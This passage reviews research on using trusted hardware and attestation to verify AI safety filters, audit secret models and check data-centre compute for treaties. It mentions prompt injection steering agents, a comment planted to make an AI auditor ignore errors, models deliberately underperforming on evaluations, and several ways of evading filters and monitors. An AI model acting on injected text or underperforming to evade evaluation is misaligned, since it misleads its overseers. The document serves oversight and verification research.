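Allen and colleagues argue that trusted computing can do more than this. They expect guardrails inside or around the model to be inadequate as agents gain autonomy, and they argue that verified execution can provide assurances about the whole system. For example, the program that runs the agent could block it from sending a passport number to any address the customer hasn't approved. An attestation can show that this rule is in force, and the rule works even when the hidden text has fooled the model.

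This is probably the best use of the tools against prompt injection, but it covers only rules that ordinary code can check. The hidden text could still lead the agent to book an overpriced room at an approved hotel.

Wrong answers are harder still, because no short rule separates a correct diagnosis from a false one.

### Showing that a safety filter ran

The strongest case that attestation can say something about safety comes from Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. Developers of AI agents often claim to check every reply with a safety filter, or guardrail, and users can't tell whether they do. The researchers' system lets a developer prove it without revealing how the agent works:

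1. The developer puts a public program, which contains the filter, into a TEE. The hardware measures it.
2. The program then loads the developer's private agent and passes all the agent's inputs and outputs through the filter.
3. For each reply, the TEE signs the program's measurement together with a hash of the user's message and the reply.
4. The user compares the measurement with that of the public program, and the hash with the conversation.

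A developer who skips the filter can't produce a valid proof. In tests, the check detected all 10 attempts to change the filter's code, all 100 attempts to alter the attestation, and all 100 attempts to alter the reply. Running in the TEE made filtering and replying 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation added a tenth of a second. The TEE machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour, though only about $0.19 compared with one cent.

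This directly addresses false advertising, which neither a privacy guarantee nor a proof of the model's identity would expose. A user who prefers filtered agents could choose one based on evidence.

A reply can carry a valid proof and still be harmful, because the filter can miss unsafe content. On a public set of toxic conversations, the filter in the experiment, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of its alarms were false. Because the filter is public, a dishonest developer can also keep testing against it until a harmful reply gets through. Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise their system as proof of safety.

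In their prototype, the program in the TEE called both the agent's model and Llama Guard over the internet, and outside companies ran them. The attestation shows that the program requested a safety check, but the user has to trust those companies to have run the right model. Running Llama Guard inside a TEE too would close this gap but cost more.

### Secrecy and the detection of abuse

A provider that can't read prompts can't inspect them for abuse, so the encryption that protects a lawyer's merger agreement also protects someone using the model to write fraudulent emails or plan an attack.

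The proposed solution is to run the checks inside the protected machine. OpenAI, for example, plans to receive only the type and severity of a problem. Customers could use attestation to confirm that the checker sends out nothing else. Proof-of-Guardrail suggests that the mechanism can work, although it was not designed to hide conversations from the developer.

False alarms are a serious problem when abuse is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is abusive, and a checker catches 90% of abuse while wrongly flagging 1% of innocent conversations. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000. An ordinary provider can have staff read the flagged conversations. A provider that has promised secrecy must either act on alarms that are wrong more than 99% of the time or read conversations that are nearly all innocent.

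The provider could tune the checker to raise fewer alarms, but the checker would then miss more abuse. The provider could also ask flagged customers to reveal their conversations, which honest businesses might accept but criminals would refuse.

Careful criminals can also split a harmful project into harmless-looking questions. To connect these questions, the checker needs records of earlier conversations, perhaps across several accounts. The protected machine must then keep sensitive data for much longer than a single request, and the stored data becomes a target for intruders.

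Customers want to read the checker's code to make sure it doesn't spy on them, but publishing the code helps people evade the checker. A compromise would be to publish the code that sends reports and keep the detection model secret. If that code can send only one of eight fixed reports per conversation, each report carries at most three bits of information, far too little to reproduce a prompt. But the provider could learn from even one bit that a customer had criticised the government, if somebody had secretly trained the detection model to look for that. So customers would still need someone they trust to examine the model.

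Finally, a provider learns about new kinds of misuse partly by reading real examples. Inside a sealed service, the checker finds only what its designers anticipated, so they would have to learn about new methods from victims, volunteers or less private services.

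## Can outsiders use the tools to check what an AI developer does?

Customers can't examine a secret model themselves, so they depend on outside auditors, who depend on the developer for access. Companies that sell the three tools seldom mention audits, but AI governance researchers discuss them often. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how third parties can gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights.

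McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) point out in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that anyone can test a model through its public interface, but developers heavily restrict deeper access, for example to the model's internal signals or to a version without safety filters. Even METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the British and American government institutes get varying amounts of access. The post appeared on the website of Tinfoil, which sells private AI services and would profit if confidential computing became the remedy, but its description of the problem matches what independent researchers write.

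Suppose a government institute has written 500 secret questions to test whether a model would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. If the institute sends them through the public interface, the developer can read them and train its next model to refuse only those 500. The institute also can't tell whether customers will get the same model that answered. If the developer hands over the weights instead, it has to trust the institute's security as much as its own.

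### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose that both sides send their secrets to a TEE running a program that everyone can inspect:

1. Preparation. If the model is too big for the TEE that will run the test, another TEE compresses it and signs a statement linking the hash of the compressed version to the hash of the original.
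2. Audit. The developer and the institute each check the attestation of a fresh TEE, then send it the encrypted weights and the encrypted questions. The TEE runs the test and releases one overall result. It signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.
3. Use. A TEE that serves customers loads the model only if its hash matches the one in the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking the prompt, the reply, the model and the test result.

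If a certified model later gives a customer instructions for making a weapon, the customer can show the regulator signed evidence that the audit missed something. The TEE releases only a single result because the institute's test program, which is also secret, could hide pieces of the developer's weights in a longer report.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. They used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which can't use a GPU and have limited memory, so they compressed the weights to 4 bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered exam questions, summaries and replies to toxic messages.

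| | Enclave, 4-bit model | Ordinary machine with the same number of cores, 4-bit model | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers to exam questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave was only about 10% slower than the ordinary machine, so nearly all of the slowdown comes from not using a GPU. At these speeds, a test of 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours in the enclave and about 8 minutes on the GPU. Inference in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put it at 21.7 times, but in their price table that ratio is for the ordinary machine.

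They expect confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. This estimate looks cautious, because confidential mode slowed the H100 only slightly in tests by Chrapek and colleagues.

Compression is a bigger problem than cost. The compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on the exam questions than the full model, although a different context size may account for part of the gap. An audit of the compressed model therefore shows only roughly how the model that customers use performs.

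Everyone also has to trust Amazon, which makes the enclave. The two sides could repeat the audit on TEEs from several makers, and readers could then rely on whichever maker they trust. But the weights and the questions would then be in more places, and one broken TEE could leak them.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot of the same idea on one of its own commercial models, under the name double-blind evaluation. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied the software that coordinated the two sides. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two of OpenMined's earlier systems for privacy-preserving audits as case studies. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing institute AVERI and then Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased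 prompts on confidential GPUs in Google's cloud. The evaluators never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind never saw the prompts or the responses.

The pilot shows that the method works outside a university, although Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model from 2025. A weakness that gets little attention in the announcement is that Google both made the model and runs the data centres that held the secret questions. This gives Google the kind of physical access that an attack like TEE.fail needs. Imamura recommends that a party with no reason to cheat either side should host such audits, which for a Google model would presumably mean somebody else's data centre.

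### Looking beyond test scores

An evaluator who sees only a model's answers may not notice that it is answering badly on purpose, or that it still has dangerous knowledge its developer tried to remove. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal, would let evaluators study signals from inside the model without seeing the raw weights, while a controlled exit limits how much information leaves the TEE. This seems worth building, but deciding how much may leave will be harder than with a single test score, because internal signals contain far more information.

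A regulator may also have questions about a company's code or records, such as whether its software deletes prompts after a day. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) places an AI model inside a TEE as the auditor. The model can list, search and read the company's files. The regulator sends it questions, and a filter lets out only four answers: true, false, unsure or error.

A choice among four answers carries at most two bits, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits, too few to reconstruct a 256-bit key, let alone a codebase. This limit applies to each session, so the company would also have to cap the number of sessions. The time the auditor takes to answer could leak a little more. Rowstron suggests making this time constant but hasn't implemented it.

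Rowstron, who works at the British research funding agency ARIA, tested the system on the code for 21 published computer science papers. The auditor checked five properties of each codebase, such as whether it implements the system the paper describes. When Rowstron paired papers with the wrong code, the auditor detected the mismatch.

Real companies may be less cooperative than published researchers. A company writes the files that the AI auditor reads, so it can plant a comment telling the auditor to ignore errors. Rowstron accepts that nothing can fully prevent this, and relies on a signed chain of hashes recording everything the auditor read. Investigators could use the chain to prove that the planted text was there, but the company keeps the detailed record, so the chain deters cheating only if a court can force the company to disclose that record. The prototype also sent its reasoning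 to an outside model the company chose, so another AI provider saw some of the code.

The regulator also can't tell whether the company runs the code that the auditor read. Imamura's certificates, which tie the hash of secret source code to the measurement of the running program, would let the regulator check this. Imamura also sketches, but hasn't built, a version for models. Its certificate would link the hash of secret weights to their score on a benchmark, and an open-source server would confirm that it had loaded the same weights.

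Such certificates don't prevent cherry-picking, because a developer could run the audit under twenty slightly different settings and publish the best result with a genuine certificate. Imamura proposes that whoever relies on the certificate should specify the settings in advance.

Adding more AI auditors helps less than one might expect if they resemble each other. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a formula from survey statistics. If *n* auditors tend to miss the same faults, with correlation ρ, they are worth only

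*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, ten auditors count as 1.8, and no number of them counts as more than two. An auditor built on the developer's own model would probably share many of its blind spots.

Outsiders may also want to check what a developer looks for when it monitors its customers. In *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, another 2026 proposal, the two sides sign a plan that lists the permitted questions, and an open-source classifier in a TEE evaluates only those. The developer can't look for anything else without the other side's signature. This would partly address the worry that a secret misuse detector could also flag criticism of the government.

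### What a law or treaty would have to check

An audit covers the model or code that a developer submits, but a law or treaty that limits AI also has to deal with whatever the developer does not submit.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two kinds of limit on AI training. If an agreement bans training altogether, inspectors have to confirm that the monitored chips only run approved models. If it allows training up to a certain size, they have to confirm how much training took place. The second kind is probably harder to verify but lets some development continue, and Lui warns against relying entirely on the first.

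Either way, operators would have to declare what their chips do. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that keeps a log in which each entry records, in hashed form, that a server ran a certain model on certain data and produced certain outputs. The log is useful only if it has three properties:

- Accuracy: the job really used the model and the amount of computing that the operator declared.
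- Adherence: the job followed the rules, for example by using an approved model with its safety filters on.
- Completeness: the log leaves out very little of the computing that took place.

Gloria Z wrote the post during a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for limits on AI development. The post does not necessarily represent MIRI's views. Gloria Z argues that TEEs could provide much of the accuracy and adherence. An inspector would check that an approved program is running, much as the lawyer's laptop did before sending the merger agreement. The program would pass every prompt through the filters and log the computing used, so the inspector would never need to read a conversation.

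Companies are already building attested services because customers want privacy, and inspectors could reuse much of that work. This would help because governments would struggle to make companies build an elaborate inspection system from scratch. Customer demand is a good reason to expect progress on ordinary attestation, but customers won't pay for protection against a hostile state.

Checking that a developer has disclosed all its computations is much harder than checking the ones it discloses. An attestation describes one virtual machine. The server's operator can start a second one that trains a forbidden model, and the first machine's attestation would still be true.

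Even a small share of hidden computation matters. If each of the 10,000 GPUs performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and the operator hides 1% of the operations, the hidden total is 10¹⁷ a second, or 10²⁴ in about 116 days. MIRI's proposed treaty sets its strict threshold for training at 10²⁴ operations.

Milder agreements can tolerate more error. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants AI companies to report regularly how much of their computing goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. The basic way to cheat, Lifland says, is to do the forbidden work on computers that nobody effectively monitors. In a companion piece, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that ordinary company logs aren't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that additional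 measures could limit the error to about 6%.

Their example is a company that cuts its capabilities research from 66% of its computing to 20%, and an error of 6% would hardly obscure that change. But the same error would be far too large for checking compliance with a strict limit on training, because if an operator could hide 6% of the 10,000 GPUs, it would reach 10²⁴ operations in less than three weeks.

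### How ready the methods are

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods for governing AI models once they are in use. It rates attested inference in a TEE as "near-term", meaning the technology exists and needs roughly two to three years of integration. Zero-knowledge proofs of inference "require R&D", meaning about five to ten years.

Both ratings may already be a little pessimistic because Ansari relied on AI companies' documentation from May 2026, before FlashProve, Google DeepMind's pilot and OpenAI's test of private inference. One person assigned all the ratings. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed with five and was slightly more conservative about the other two.

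Fifteen of the 20 methods in the same taxonomy already have some commercial basis, but Ansari finds them reliable only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skill. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 1 December 2026) reviewed the methods for checking what data centres compute and concluded that they aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let data centres resume permitted work, which would make a treaty cheaper and perhaps more likely. David disclaims expertise and used AI heavily to research and write the post, so it is weak evidence alone, but its conclusion agrees with Ansari's.

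Earlier work was more hopeful about the timetable. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) judged that countries could verify each other's data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, using special hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. Shih, Song and colleagues (November 2026), a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, argued in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could widen the scope for cooperation between the two countries, and examined its limits.

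### When the suspect owns the hardware

In a treaty, the party most likely to cheat owns the servers, can take its time opening them and may have an intelligence service. TEEs are weakest against this kind of adversary. Gloria Z calls extracting keys from the memory bus "relatively low-hanging fruit" for a state, and considers the chip makers' signing keys an even harder problem. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so China would have to trust that none of them would certify a fake chip for the American government.

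Gloria Z's long-term answer is open hardware, meaning chip designs that anyone can inspect. Some security chips already have open designs, including one in Chromebooks. But a published design doesn't show that the factory followed it.

Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on the chip. They take far too much computation to cover everything a frontier data centre does, and proofs of whole training runs are even further from being practical.

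A proof also covers only the computation that someone chose to prove. A data centre's operator could supply valid proofs for a million chatbot replies while other servers there train a banned model. This would remain true even if proofs took less computation or TEEs were unbreakable.

Governance researchers therefore combine the tools with other methods. To guard against physical attacks, for example, inspectors could seal the servers in tamper-evident enclosures, which show whether anyone has opened them. Nuclear inspectors already do this with sensitive equipment. An operator who still installed an interposer would have to forge the seal or explain why it was broken. The inspectors would have to check each machine before sealing it, since the operator could have tampered with it earlier.

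Inspectors can also count the chips, but they can't see what a chip is computing by looking at it. Gloria Z suggests a test of whether a GPU is running its declared job. The inspector asks for a calculation that uses the declared model's weights and sets a short deadline. A GPU with a different model in memory can't load the right weights in time.

Rerunning a sample of jobs on a trusted machine reduces dependence on the operator's hardware. The operator commits to its log, inspectors pick entries at random, and the trusted machine reruns those jobs. If 1% of the entries are false, 300 random checks will find at least one about 95% of the time. Both countries would have to trust this machine, but examining a few machines together is far easier than securing every server in a data centre. In one arrangement Gloria Z describes, all encrypted traffic also passes through a gateway. The operator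 has to match randomly chosen packets to log entries, which makes it harder to leave a job out of the log.

Recomputation, like a proof, doesn't expose the idle weights in a Hollow-LLM attack, so the operator could still overstate how much computing a job used.

Sensors outside the computer can be used to look for undeclared work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a coil around a GPU's power cable and recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the GPU was idle, running AI models (inference) or training them. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to data from the permitted activities, idling and inference, so it needed no examples of cheating. The statistical model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, it detected all 188 training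 episodes, typically within three seconds.

This is impressive for a device that needs no help from the operator and reads no data. It raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but at that rate monitoring 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 a day, so inspectors would need a way to filter them. An operator could also defeat the method simply by secretly training a model during the initial recording. The monitor would then learn to treat training as normal and might miss it from then on, without any sign that something is wrong. Inspectors would therefore need to control the recording.

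None of these methods helps with a data centre that the inspectors don't know about. To find one, governments would have to rely on satellites, electricity use, informants and records of who bought the chips.

### Assessors inside the company

Companies have also started to give outsiders internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

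People with this kind of access can learn things that no attestation covers. They can ask why the company chose one test over another, whether an earlier test went badly, and what a team plans to train next month. They may also hear about undeclared projects. If the results look odd, they can come up with new questions right away, whereas a TEE runs the test it was given. They can also judge whether a benchmark measures anything that matters.

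But outsiders then have to trust the assessors' account of what they saw, and the assessors often have to trust the company's account of its records. Ghanem and Al-Bander stress that generous access doesn't make evidence trustworthy if the company could have altered it. Six people also can't watch millions of jobs, or confirm that the model they examined in October is the one customers are using in December. An attested audit can automatically check that the model is the same by comparing hashes. It can also keep the test secret from the developer, which is difficult for assessors who run it on the developer's computers.

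Attested evidence has a corresponding weakness, because it can be accurate but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study of 3,413 public web addresses in which the measuring software stopped reading at a fixed size limit and so may have recorded only part of the response from 82 of them. The hashes of those records were correct, and hardware could have attested to every one, but they did not cover any missing text. An AI company could likewise provide perfect attestations for nine of its ten data centres. An assessor is more likely to learn about the tenth from informal conversations with the engineers than from the attestations.

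The two methods would work well together inside one company. The assessors could choose the tests and settings, which would prevent the cherry-picking that Imamura describes, and attestation could show that the company ran those tests on the model it serves. Rival governments are very unlikely to let each other's inspectors read staff messages and attend meetings, so they would have to rely more heavily on seals, sensors and trusted machines. Ansari says no current method can handle that kind of adversary.
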